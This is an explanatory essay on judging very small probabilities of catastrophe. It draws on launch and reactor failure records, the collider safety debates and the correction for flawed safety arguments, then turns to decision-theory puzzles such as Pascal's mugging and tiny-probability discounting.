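| Delta | about 1 | Built from the earlier Thor rocket |
| Nuclear reactors | 4 to 10 | Compared with the Reactor Safety Study |

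Delta had no detectable excess because its designers had replaced the components that proved unreliable on Thor. Thor had failed in five of its ten launches in its first year.

The multiples for Atlas and Molniya/Soyuz depend on how the team divided the improvement between known and unknown faults, which is partly a matter of judgment. Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that other methods give quite different early failure rates for the same launches. The evidence that early launches fail more often is stronger. Across 15 launch systems from several countries, 28% of each system's first five launches failed on average, compared with about 7% of all launches of the 19 systems they studied.

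### Counting meltdowns

Benjamin and colleagues counted three reactor accidents with melted cores (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima) in 15,080 reactor-years up to the end of 2012. That is about 1 in 5,000 per reactor-year, four times the 1 in 20,000 that Rasmussen's team had calculated. The first two accidents came within the first 4,000 reactor-years, a rate of 1 in 2,000, or ten times the calculated rate.

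Somewhat more than 400 reactors have operated worldwide since 2012, so the total is now about 21,000 reactor-years, with no further core melt at a commercial plant. The result also depends on whether the three reactors that melted at Fukushima count as one accident or three:

| What is counted | End of 2012 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Three accidents | 1 in 5,000 (4 times the estimate) | 1 in 7,000 (3 times) |
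| Five melted reactors | 1 in 3,000 (7 times) | 1 in 4,200 (5 times) |

Both counts are valid. Someone who wants to know how often reactors melt down, or how much damage to expect, should count reactors. Someone testing whether the original estimate could be right should count accidents, because the three meltdowns were not independent. One tsunami flooded the whole site. Including smaller accidents in which some fuel melted, such as those at Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966 and Saint-Laurent in France in 1980, would give a higher rate.

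Three accidents are very few to calculate a multiplier from. If Rasmussen's figure had been exactly right for every reactor in the world, there would still have been a 4% chance of three or more accidents by the end of 2012, and a 9% chance by now. So the record is evidence that 1 in 20,000 was too low, but it isn't conclusive. An actual rate of 1 in 7,000 would be within the factor of five that the team allowed for error. The team was also estimating the risk for American reactors, and only one of the three accidents, Three Mile Island, happened in the United States.

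The multiple of ten is weaker still, because it comes from a period that ends with an accident. An analyst who stopped counting the day before Fukushima would have found about 1 in 7,000, the same as today. If operators and regulators learned from the early accidents, an average over 60 years overstates the present risk. Since Chernobyl there has been one accident in roughly 17,000 reactor-years, close to Rasmussen's estimate, but a single accident can't establish a rate.

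### Using a multiplier as a margin

Engineers routinely allow for costs and weights that exceed their estimates, and Benjamin and colleagues recommend doing the same for risk. The decision-maker sets the highest total risk they would accept, then divides it by a multiplier to get the limit for the calculated risk. If the highest acceptable total risk is 1 in 200 and the multiplier is five, the calculated risk must be 1 in 1,000 or lower.

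They suggest a multiplier of about two for a new system that uses proven technology, under little time pressure, in an organisation that puts safety first. For new technology under significant time pressure, they suggest about three if managers put safety first and listen to their staff. If management is instead hierarchical and gives cost or schedule the same priority as safety, the multiplier rises to about five. It can reach ten under extreme pressure.

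The margin shrinks as a system flies more. In their data the total risk halved after about 40 flights, and they would drop the margin after 125 flights of the same or an equivalent system, provided the failure rate had clearly levelled off. But they fitted a smooth curve, whereas Hamlin found that the Shuttle's risk changed in steps. It dropped by about 40% with the redesign after Challenger. It then rose by about 80% in 1998, when NASA stopped using Freon to apply the foam on the fuel tank and more foam began to strike the Shuttle. It fell by about 35% after foam damage destroyed Columbia on the 113th flight. Flying reduces risk only if somebody finds a fault and fixes it, and a change made for another reason can undo the gain.

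Benjamin and colleagues intend the multiplier only for a full assessment that agrees with experience of similar systems. Multiplying a manager's guess of 1 in 100,000 by five gives 1 in 20,000, which is still a guess. They also assume that unknown risks rise and fall with known ones, because good repairs often protect against more than the fault that prompted them. After Columbia, for example, NASA began inspecting Shuttles in orbit for foam damage, and the inspections could also reveal damage from tiny meteoroids.

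Other improvements reduce only the dangers included in the calculation. A third identical pump may cut the calculated risk a thousandfold but do nothing about the unlisted dangers, and the proper multiplier would then be far larger than five. A multiplier based on rockets that often failed is therefore least reliable when the calculated chance is extremely small.

### When nothing quite compares

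A reference class is the set of past cases used to estimate how often something happens, and several could be used for the Shuttle. Ullian's rockets failed about 4% of the time. Worldwide, 390 of 4,378 launches between 1957 and 1999 failed, or 9%. The failure rate was 28% for the first five launches of a new system and zero for earlier American crewed flights. The choice of class would matter a great deal to someone deciding whether the risk was 2% or 10%, but it mattered much less for judging the managers' claim of 1 in 100,000, which none of these classes could support.

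Anyone who wants a low risk estimate can keep narrowing the class of cases until it contains no accidents. But by the rule of three, each case they exclude shortens the record and so raises the highest risk consistent with it. A class with ten members and no disasters is compatible with a risk of about one in four.

Even if no class fits the whole system, some of its parts may have a longer record. By the time of Feynman's report, the Shuttle's main engines had run for about 250,000 seconds and had failed seriously about 16 times, with only three failures in the second half of that time. Feynman guessed that at least one more surprise would turn up in the next 250,000 seconds. Each engine fired for about 500 seconds per mission, so 250,000 seconds was equivalent to one engine flying 500 missions, and his guess comes to 1 in 500 per engine per mission. That was generous, because if failures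 had continued at the rate of the second half, there would have been six, or about 1 in 83. Both rates are far higher than the 1 in 100,000 that NASA's managers also claimed for the engines.

Near misses can also provide evidence when the record is short. Feynman pointed out that if the risk of failure is not tiny, flights should show troubles and near failures well before a disaster, and that NASA had seen such warnings. Analysts can't turn near misses into a precise probability without knowing how often such events become accidents. But a system that often comes close to disaster is unlikely to have a risk as low as 1 in 100,000. An absence of near misses is reassuring only if people were looking for them.

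If a technology has no comparable cases, no long-tested parts and no careful record of near misses, experience neither supports nor contradicts a low estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

### Disasters that leave no observers

People outside the Shuttle survived its failures and could count them, but nobody would survive human extinction to count it. So anyone who looks back over history will find that humanity has survived so far, however dangerous the past was.

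If 1,000 inhabited planets each had a 1% chance per year of a catastrophe that kills everyone, about 366 would still have people after a century. If the yearly chance were 1 in 10,000, about 990 would. In both cases, historians on the surviving planets would find a century without extinction and might conclude from the rule of three that the yearly risk is below 3%. Surviving historians would reach the same conclusion if the risk were 10% a year, although very few planets would then have any.

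In 2010 Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this gap in the record the "anthropic shadow". Philosophers disagree about how much it matters. On one view, survivors were certain to find a clean record, so they can't learn anything about the risk from it. On the other, their survival is itself evidence about the risk, because survival is more likely on a safe planet. The answer depends on whether people should treat their own existence as something that might not have happened, which more accident data can't settle.

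The problem affects only disasters that would eliminate the people keeping the records, so it doesn't weaken the evidence on reactors or rockets. Researchers can also partly work around it with other evidence. Astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids arrive from the Moon's craters, which record impacts that would have left no observers had they happened on Earth. Smaller disasters and near misses also leave witnesses. But a newly invented technology has no record comparable to the Moon's craters.

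## Allowing for the chance that the analysis is mistaken

When no record can confirm a low estimate, we have to rely on the reasoning behind it. Careful people make mistakes in long arguments much more often than once in a billion attempts, so it is hard to accept a calculated chance of one in a billion as the true chance. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) works out how to allow for such mistakes when judging the risk of catastrophes that could kill a billion people or more.

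### What the reported figure leaves out

Suppose the authors of a report put the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Strictly, they have estimated the chance of catastrophe if their argument is sound. Anyone deciding whether to go ahead needs the overall chance. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

P(X|A) is the chance of X if A is true, which is the one in a billion. Ord and colleagues imagined an argument that looks very solid, with only a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw. They also supposed that catastrophe would be unlikely even then, and gave it another 1 in 1,000:

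(1/1,000,000,000 × 999/1,000) + (1/1,000 × 1/1,000) = about 1 in 1,000,000

The answer is a thousand times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the chance that the analysis is flawed. Even a proof that a catastrophe is impossible has this problem, because it sets P(X|A) at zero but could itself be wrong.

Doubt about the analysis raises an estimate of one in a billion, even though a mistake could just as easily have made the danger look too large. This is because the true chance could be much higher than one in a billion but only very slightly lower. The same doubts would hardly change a reported chance of 10%, and they would lower a reported chance of 99.9999999%.

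### How often arguments fail

To estimate P(A), Ord and colleagues divide an argument into theory, model and calculation. Someone working out whether an asteroid will hit the Earth takes a theory of gravity, builds a model by deciding which bodies to include and where they are now, and then calculates the paths. The theory and model don't have to be perfectly true, only accurate enough for the purpose, as Newton's laws are for most asteroids. If T, M and C mean that the theory is adequate, the model is adequate and the calculation is correct, then:

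P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

If the theory has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, the model 1 in 100 and the calculation 1 in 1,000, the argument has about a 1.1% chance of being flawed. Nearly all of that chance comes from the model, so rechecking the calculation would barely reduce it.

Capable people have made errors of each kind. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old without allowing for heat from radioactivity, which nobody had yet discovered. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

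Retractions of scientific papers give a rough idea of how common serious flaws are. Journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000 of the biomedical papers in one large database, but researchers estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. To estimate how often people slip in arithmetic, Ord and colleagues used hospital studies, which suggested that 1% to 2% of doses were wrong even though staff know that a wrong dose could kill. They assumed that risk analysts do better, though not by many orders of magnitude, and suggested a 1 in 1,000 chance of error in each simple calculation.

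Neither rate applies directly to a physicist's safety report. Physics may be less prone to error than medicine, and a panel judging whether an experiment could destroy the world gets more scrutiny than most authors. But journals retract a paper only after somebody notices a flaw, so retractions undercount flawed papers.

Another difficulty is that many errors don't affect the conclusion. If every misprint counts as a flaw, P(not A) will be high, but P(X|not A) should be low, because the danger will usually be as small as reported. If only errors that invalidate the argument count, P(not A) falls and P(X|not A) rises. Combining the error rate for all flaws with the danger from only the worst ones exaggerates the risk.

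### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

During the Second World War, the physicist Edward Teller worried that an atomic explosion might heat the air enough to fuse its nitrogen nuclei, starting a reaction that would spread through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe, who led the bomb project's theoretical division, found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculation, according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*. Teller then studied the question with Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin. Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* dates their report to 1946, the year after the first nuclear explosions. Los Alamos National Laboratory has since released the report.

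The three physicists compared the energy that fusion would add to hot air with the energy the air would lose as radiation. Where they were unsure, they chose the assumption that made disaster more likely. They still found that losses always exceeded gains. The margin narrowed as the air got hotter, but no bomb then under consideration could heat the air enough to make the margin worrying.

Worst-case assumptions protect against getting a quantity wrong, but not against leaving out a mechanism. The physicists acknowledged this, mentioning a remote possibility that the air might burn in some less simple way than they had modelled. They also called further work "highly desirable", because their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

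They gave no probability of catastrophe. In 1959, however, the writer Pearl Buck reported that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, had been prepared to stop if the chance of global catastrophe was above three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found nothing in the physicists' analysis that could have produced this figure. When he asked Bethe about it through an intermediary in 2000, Bethe thought that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large.

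### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen device at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, in a test called Castle Bravo. The designers had predicted a yield of five or six megatons, according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, but the device produced 15. They had overlooked that high-energy neutrons would split lithium-7, one form of lithium in the fuel, and produce tritium, a fuel for fusion. Fallout exposed about 665 islanders to excessive radiation. It also reached a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died.

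Ord and colleagues use Bravo as an example of a model failing in a serious experiment with known high stakes. But Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), in the official history *Castle Bravo*, report that the designers had also calculated an upper limit for the yield, at the request of the scientists running the test. The limit, which they sent by radiotelegram on 18 February, allowed for 15 megatons. The planners used the maximum yield to decide how to protect people and the most probable yield to decide how to protect equipment. William Ogle, who commanded the scientific group, had assumed an even higher maximum when he set safe distances for aircraft, and this may have saved lives.

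Kunkle and Ristvet also think fallout would have reached the inhabited atolls even if Bravo's yield had been as designed, because a later test in the series yielded seven megatons and produced a cloud of roughly similar size. The more harmful mistake was in predicting the fallout. In 1952 a 10-megaton test called Mike had left puzzlingly little measurable contamination. Partly for that reason, the planners thought they could carry out Operation Castle without evacuating the nearby atolls. But Bravo's debris came down from the stratosphere sooner than they expected.

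So the planners' allowance for error in the yield was large enough, but it couldn't protect the islanders from a separate error about where the debris would go. A generous margin on one part of a model doesn't cover errors in the other parts.

### The first collider scare

In 1999 members of the public worried that a new particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), might destroy the Earth. The main concern was a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that contains strange quarks as well as the ordinary kinds. If a stable, negatively charged strangelet formed, it might absorb nearby nuclei and keep growing until it had consumed the planet.

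Brookhaven asked four physicists to report on the danger. They declared a strangelet catastrophe "firmly excluded" by theory, as *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) recounts. They also pointed to cosmic rays, fast particles from space that have been striking the Moon for billions of years without turning it into strange matter. Physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, made a similar argument based on stars and put the chance of catastrophe below 2 in 100 million over RHIC's planned ten years.

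Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, objected that these limits were too high to be reassuring on their own. With six billion people alive, the CERN group's limit allowed up to 120 expected deaths. The Brookhaven panel's most cautious limit, 1 in 100,000, allowed 60,000. Kent doubted that anyone would have authorised RHIC if it had been certain to kill exactly 120 people.

The CERN group had also written that it would be safe to run RHIC for 500 million years, which is 50 million runs of ten years each. If the risk were equal to their upper limit, the chance of destroying the Earth in that time would be 63%.

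Kent stressed that these figures were upper limits and that the true risk might be zero. But in a note he added in 2015, he pointed out that the limits were weaker than they looked, because at the Brookhaven panel's limits the Moon would still have had a 37% chance of surviving. The 95% standard behind the rule of three would have tripled the limits.

After Kent's criticism, the Brookhaven panel withdrew its reassuring descriptions of the limits and relied on theory instead. As far as Kent knew, Brookhaven never sought new authorisation. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), press interest did not return either.

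The argument from cosmic rays had another flaw. In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark noticed that the physicists had not allowed for the anthropic shadow. They corrected for this and still found that the annual risk was below one in a trillion, lower than the CERN group's limit. Kent's paper also misstated one of the Brookhaven limits by a factor of two for 12 years, but this did not materially affect his argument.

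### Black holes and independent arguments

CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC) revived the debate in 2008, mainly because of worries that it might create microscopic black holes. CERN commissioned a safety assessment, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, in which Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) calculated that more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least the LHC's collision energy had struck the Earth since it formed. The Earth had therefore already undergone the equivalent of about 100,000 complete LHC programmes, and the Sun about a billion.

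This comparison has a gap. A black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving fast and might pass straight through the Earth, while one made in the LHC's head-on collisions could be slow enough to stay. Ellis and colleagues offered several further reasons for thinking the LHC safe:

- **Evaporation.** Physicists expect tiny black holes to vanish almost at once by giving off Hawking radiation, though nobody has observed this radiation directly.
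- **Charge.** If black holes didn't evaporate, most would carry an electric charge, so the Earth and the Sun would have stopped the fast ones made by cosmic rays. Both bodies have survived.
- **Dense stars.** White dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop even uncharged black holes. If such black holes grew fast enough to threaten the Earth, they would have destroyed these stars too quickly for astronomers to see such old ones.

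Suppose each of these three arguments has a 1 in 100 chance of being wrong. If they are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 1 in 1,000,000. But a single error can make all three wrong. If such shared errors account for 5% of each argument's chance of being wrong, the chance that all three are wrong is about 1 in 2,000.

Kent had warned that the cosmic-ray limits for RHIC depended on theoretical assumptions, and so were not independent of the theoretical arguments. For the LHC, one of the connections between the arguments helps the case for safety. A black hole would lose its charge by a process that relies on much the same physics as Hawking radiation. If that physics is wrong, the black hole probably wouldn't evaporate, but it would probably keep its charge, and the survival of the Earth and the Sun would then be evidence of safety.

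Ord and colleagues praised the thoroughness of the LHC arguments but didn't think the safety report should be the final word. To illustrate why, they supposed that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people alive, the overall chance of catastrophe would have to be below about 1 in 6.5 million. If the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of catastrophe given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume such a low figure without a substantial argument.

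The structure of the LHC case provides part of such an argument. An error about white dwarfs would leave the arguments from evaporation and charge intact, so there would still be reason to think a catastrophe unlikely. The chance of catastrophe should be set high only for errors that defeat all three arguments.

### Does the correction apply to everything?

Michelangelo Mangano, a CERN physicist who helped write the LHC safety assessment, heard Ord present the argument at a conference in Oxford in 2008. "I can apply that estimate of a 1-in-1,000 chance to everything," he objected, according to Reason's *A 1-in-1,000 Chance of Gotterdammerung*. Ord replied that the analysis should apply only to experiments that threaten humanity's survival.

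That reply is incomplete, because nobody can strictly prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues give a better one. Nobody knows a plausible way for a dropped pencil to cause a catastrophe, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to cause one, and the two possibilities cancel out. The correction therefore matters when someone has described a specific mechanism that makes one choice more dangerous than the other. Physicists had described speculative mechanisms of this kind for colliders. How much evidence a mechanism needs before the possibilities no longer cancel out is still open to dispute.

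*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the LHC at less than 10⁻⁴⁰. It notes that he gave this figure in a talk and that physicists had not published one. A number that small hardly affects the overall estimate of the risk, because even a one in a trillion chance of a mistake in the argument would almost certainly outweigh it.

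Ord gave 1 in 1,000 as the chance of a flaw in the argument, but Reason's headline presented it as the chance that the LHC would destroy the world. The magazine added a correction giving his overall estimate of the chance of catastrophe as between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000,000. If he was still using 1 in 1,000 for the flaw, he must have put the chance of catastrophe given a flaw at between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000.

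### What if the argument is worthless?

P(X|not A) is the most important number in the formula and the hardest to estimate. The table keeps the reported chance at one in a billion and the chance of a flaw at 1 in 1,000.

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Overall chance | Multiple of the reported chance |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
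| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 500,000,000 | 2 |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 1 |

Lowering this guess by a factor of 1,000, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000,000, almost eliminates the correction, while raising it by the same factor turns a remote danger into one that hardly anyone would accept. A critic who picks a high value and a developer who picks a low one can therefore agree about how reliable the argument is and still reach very different conclusions.

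One way to estimate P(X|not A) is to imagine learning that the argument is worthless and judge X from the remaining evidence. For a strangelet disaster, strange matter would have to be stable, negatively charged strangelets would have to be possible, and the collider would have to produce one. The strangelet would then have to survive and start absorbing nuclei. Kent thought these last two steps plausible if the first three conditions held, so they barely lower the probability. If each of the first three had a 1 in 10 chance given that the argument failed, the chance of catastrophe would be about 1 in 1,000. But the 1 in 10 figures are guesses, and the conditions may not be independent.

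Past mistakes also provide some evidence. The known flaws in the RHIC assessments did not conceal a disaster, but the mistake about Bravo's fallout did. There are too few such cases to calculate a rate.

Ord and colleagues accept that their own argument might be wrong. They say that even if there were a 90% chance that people should take reported probabilities at face value, the remaining 10% would raise a reported probability of 1 in a billion to about 1 in 10 million. This result depends on their value of 1 in 1,000 for P(X|not A). If that value were 1 in 1,000,000, the reported probability would rise by only 10%. Whether chances this small should affect a decision is a separate question.

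It is easier to reduce P(not A), the chance that the analysis is mistaken. Ord and colleagues recommend that other people repeat the calculations, and that analysts test a model against smaller, more common accidents where they can. They also suggest having one team assess the risk and another try to show that the danger is real. Kent had made a similar proposal in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, and warned that even a one in a million chance of error is alarmingly high when the possible loss is global.

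### Counting each doubt once

The formula overlaps with the multipliers that Benjamin and colleagues recommend for unknown and underappreciated risks. If an assessment leaves out an important accident scenario, its model is flawed, so the omission could justify a multiplier or a higher P(not A).

Suppose analysts calculate a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing a spacecraft, and the record of similar craft suggests a multiplier of five. The corrected risk is 1 in 200. Someone using the formula might instead suppose that there is a 10% chance that the analysts missed something serious, and that the risk would then be 4%. The result is almost the same:

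(0.9 × 0.1%) + (0.1 × 4%) = 0.49%, or about 1 in 204

These are two descriptions of the same doubt. If the analyst multiplied by five and then applied the formula to the result, the risk would rise to 0.85%, or about 1 in 118, with no new evidence to justify the increase.

A multiplier is better when comparable systems have failed often enough to estimate one. If it comes from comparing calculated risks with actual failures, it already reflects wrong models, bad arithmetic and missing scenarios. The formula is more useful for a calculated chance as small as one in a billion, where multipliers are least reliable, because the main doubt is whether the argument works at all.

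An analyst who needs both can define A more narrowly, as "the argument is sound apart from the kinds of omission that the multiplier covers". P(not A) is then the chance that the argument has some other flaw, such as a mistaken physical theory, and P(X|not A) is the chance of catastrophe if it does.

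## Deciding when the chance is tiny and the loss is vast

People who agree on a probability, and on how far to trust it, can still disagree about what to do. If a technology had a 1 in 1,000,000 chance each year of killing all 8 billion people alive, the chance of disaster over a century would be about 1 in 10,000, so almost certainly nobody would die of it. Removing this risk would be worth more than $100 billion a year under one respectable decision rule and nothing under another.

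### Expected deaths and their price

A 1 in 1,000,000 chance each year of 8 billion deaths is an expected loss of 8,000 deaths a year. American agencies convert such figures into money with a value per statistical life, based on what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one death on average. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently uses that value for analyses with a base year of 2025. At that value, 8,000 expected deaths come to about $114 billion a year, or roughly 0.1% of what the world produces.

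The conversion prices 8 billion simultaneous deaths as though they were 8 billion separate accidents, each leaving the rest of society intact. It gives no weight to people who would have been born later. It also applies an American figure to everyone, although people in poorer countries can afford to pay much less for safety. But lowering the figure for them would mean valuing lives by income, which many people would find worse.

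Even within one country, the price put on a life involves ethical choices. The Consumer Product Safety Commission proposed valuing a child's life at twice an adult's. In a comment cited in a Federal Register notice (2026), the economist W. Kip Viscusi objected that there was no sound rationale for the commission's approach.

The method also works only for small risks. Multiplying $14.2 million by 8 billion people gives about $114 quadrillion, roughly a thousand times the world's yearly output. Nobody could pay that to prevent certain extinction. The figure makes sense only as a step in calculating the value of a small reduction in risk.

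Zhao's *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* offers a reason to decide by averages. It argues that people should think of each choice as part of a long series, and that over the whole series all but the most risk-averse would prefer always to have chosen the option with the highest expected value. This is a good argument for a health ministry, which makes thousands of decisions, but a weaker one for a risk of extinction, because extinction would end the series.

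### Rounding down to zero

The idea of ignoring very small chances goes back at least to the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli. In 1713 he described a game whose expected value is infinite, now called the St Petersburg game. In a simpler version by Gabriel Cramer, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The player wins 1 coin if that happens on the first toss, 2 if on the second, 4 if on the third, and so on. Each possible result adds half a coin to the expected value (1/2 × 1, 1/4 × 2, 1/8 × 4), and the number of possible results is unlimited. Yet Cramer thought no sensible person would pay even 20 coins to play.

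Nicolas Bernoulli's solution to the St. Petersburg game was to ignore very unlikely cases. He wrote in 1714 that cases with a very small probability "must be neglected and counted for nulls" (*Correspondence of Nicolas Bernoulli concerning the St. Petersburg Game*, translated by Richard Pulskamp). Cramer argued instead that enormous sums are hardly worth more than large ones. If any prize above about 17 million coins is worth no more than 17 million, the game is worth 13 coins.

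Bernoulli wasn't satisfied with that, but by 1728 he also saw a problem with his own answer. He thought it was impossible to say exactly when a probability becomes negligible, since there is no reason to ignore a chance of 1 in 100 but not 1 in 99. He still tried to infer the limit from people's refusal to pay 20 coins, and concluded that they must be treating 1 in 32 as zero. Anyone who used that threshold for spacecraft would have ignored the chance of losing a Shuttle, which turned out to be about 1 in 68 per flight.

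Later writers proposed lower thresholds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* describes how the naturalist Buffon arrived at 1 in 10,000 in 1777. He observed that a healthy man of 56 doesn't worry about dying in the next 24 hours, although mortality tables put the chance at about that. But the man faces this risk every day, which adds up to about 3.5% over a year. Buffon also assumed that the man was right not to worry. Condorcet proposed 1 in 144,768, according to a summary of Petra Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*.

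In 2019 the philosopher Bradley Monton revived the idea that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, however much is at stake, and named it Nicolausian discounting. He argued that people who always maximise expected utility could needlessly end up poor by paying for long shots. He left the threshold for ignoring a probability to each person's judgment, within reason. These thresholds are recommendations about how to decide, unlike the psychological thresholds of concern that seem to explain why people leave rare losses uninsured.

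Whatever the threshold, someone can get under it by dividing a risk into small enough pieces. Suppose a government ignores any chance of catastrophe of 1 in 10,000 or less, and approves 1,000 independent projects that each carry exactly that risk. The chance of at least one catastrophe is:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 = about 9.5%

The government has made the same mistake as the plant manager who ignored 20 small hazards. Nicholas Smith, who defended a version of discounting in 2014, replied that the threshold can vary between decisions, so nobody has to use the same one for all 1,000 projects. That avoids the contradiction, but an official still needs to know which projects to consider together, and a developer will want its own project judged alone.

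A more practical fix is to limit the total risk and divide that limit among the projects. If a government will accept a total risk of at most 1 in 10,000 from all 1,000 projects, each can have a risk of about 1 in 10,000,000. Kosonen similarly points out that a large group's efforts may have a non-negligible chance of averting extinction even if one person's donation has a negligible chance. She suggests, as a conservative estimate, that spending $1 billion on AI safety would plausibly reduce the risk of extinction by at least 1 in 100,000.

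Discounting has other problems. Barrington (2022) notes in *Deontological decision theory* that someone who excludes an unlikely possibility no longer cares whether the risk is small or much smaller, or how bad the outcome would be. An engineer who excluded meltdowns would therefore have no reason to make one less likely, or to move the reactor away from a city, even if either cost almost nothing.

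Sometimes every possible result is unlikely. Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, describes a game that picks a whole number at random from −1 up to some large limit and pays that many dollars. With a limit of 20,000, each result has a probability below 1 in 10,000, so a follower of Buffon would ignore them all and see no reason to play, even though the average prize is about $10,000. Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, argues that some ways of telling such cases apart from the ones people should ignore would bring back the reckless choices that discounting was supposed to prevent.

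Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* distinguishes two kinds of small probability. A lottery ticket's 1 in 1,000,000 chance of winning is known. Someone who gives a speculative theory of physics a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of being true is expressing ignorance, and might as easily have said 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a billion. A person could round down guesses of this kind and still accept the lottery odds. But the physicists' doubts about the colliders were also of this kind, so anyone who followed this rule would dismiss the dangers for which no record exists.

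### Pascal's mugging

Discounting tiny chances appeals to many philosophers because a person who doesn't do so is open to a kind of extortion that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky named Pascal's mugging in 2007. The name refers to Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of eternal happiness outweighs any earthly sacrifice that believing in God requires. In the mugging, a stranger asks for five dollars and says, without offering any evidence, that he will otherwise use magic powers to kill an unimaginable number of people in another world.

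Suppose a mugger threatens to kill 10³⁰ people unless his victim hands over some money, and the victim thinks there is a 1 in 10²⁰ chance that his story is true. The expected loss from refusing is 10¹⁰ deaths, more than the population of the Earth, so a person who follows expected value hands over the money. Trusting the mugger less doesn't help for long, because he can simply name a bigger number.

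One reply is that bigger threats are less believable. If the chance that the mugger is telling the truth falls at least as fast as the number of people he threatens to kill rises, he gains nothing by threatening more. That seems right for muggers, but people who applied it as a general rule would be almost unable to believe real evidence that their actions affected a vast number of lives. Another reply is that he is just as likely to kill the same people because the victim paid as because the victim refused, so the two possibilities cancel out, as they did for the dropped pencil.

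Neither reply justifies ignoring the risk from the technology at the start of this section. A 1 in 1,000,000 chance is a hundred trillion times larger than the chance given to the mugger's threat, and the estimate might rest on an identified mechanism whose parts have been tested. The mugging is absurd because the mugger supplies both the threat and the only reason to believe it, and can change the numbers whenever he likes, not because the possible loss is so large.

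### The devil's deals

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show that the difficulty doesn't depend on muggers or on expected value. In their example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket with a 99.9% chance of giving 10 years. He then offers 100 years at 99.8%, and keeps multiplying the years by ten and the probability by 0.999 with each new offer.

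Each exchange looks worth making. After 693 of them, the ticket is more likely to fail than to work. The person who accepts all 50,000 offers dies that night, holding a ticket that had less than a 1 in 10²¹ chance of giving them 10^50,000 years of life.

Beckstead and Thomas prove that any way of ranking such gambles must have at least one of three unpleasant features:

- **Timidity.** At some point the rule permits refusing an exchange, however much larger the prize and however slight the fall in probability.
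- **Recklessness.** The rule recommends giving up any certain good, however large, for an arbitrarily tiny chance of a sufficiently large one.
- **Non-transitivity.** A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

The same problem arises with harms. A reckless rule for avoiding harm would accept many certain deaths to avoid a tiny chance of sufficiently many more. Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, uses "fanaticism" for the view that, for any bad outcome, some tiny chance of a disaster is worse than the certainty of that outcome.

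Nicolausian discounting avoids recklessness by being timid. To repair the flaw that Pruss describes, Beckstead and Thomas rank outcomes from worst to best and ignore the extreme ends of the range, except to break ties. But any sharp threshold has odd results. If the threshold is 1 in 10,000, a 1 in 10,001 chance that everyone dies counts as no worse than a 1 in 9,999 chance that one person dies.

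A rule can also be timid by limiting how much any outcome can matter. To show what is wrong with this, Beckstead and Thomas start with a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. They then change the rescue so that it saves ten times as many people in 99% of the cases where it would have succeeded, and one fewer in the other 1%. This is clearly an improvement. After 1,000 such changes, with the same 1% losing one life each time, the rescue has a 9.9% chance of saving an enormous number of people and otherwise saves nobody. Anyone who accepts every change must prefer this to the original, but a timid rule will sometimes forbid that preference.

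Infinite rewards create worse problems for reckless rules. If any chance, however small, of a large enough finite reward beats a certain smaller one, the same chance of an infinite reward must beat it too. A reckless person will therefore give up everything for any chance above zero of eternal bliss. Reckless rules also rank some version of the St Petersburg game above every prize it offers, which is hard to make sense of. Beckstead and Thomas don't claim to know which of the three features to accept, though they lean against non-transitivity.

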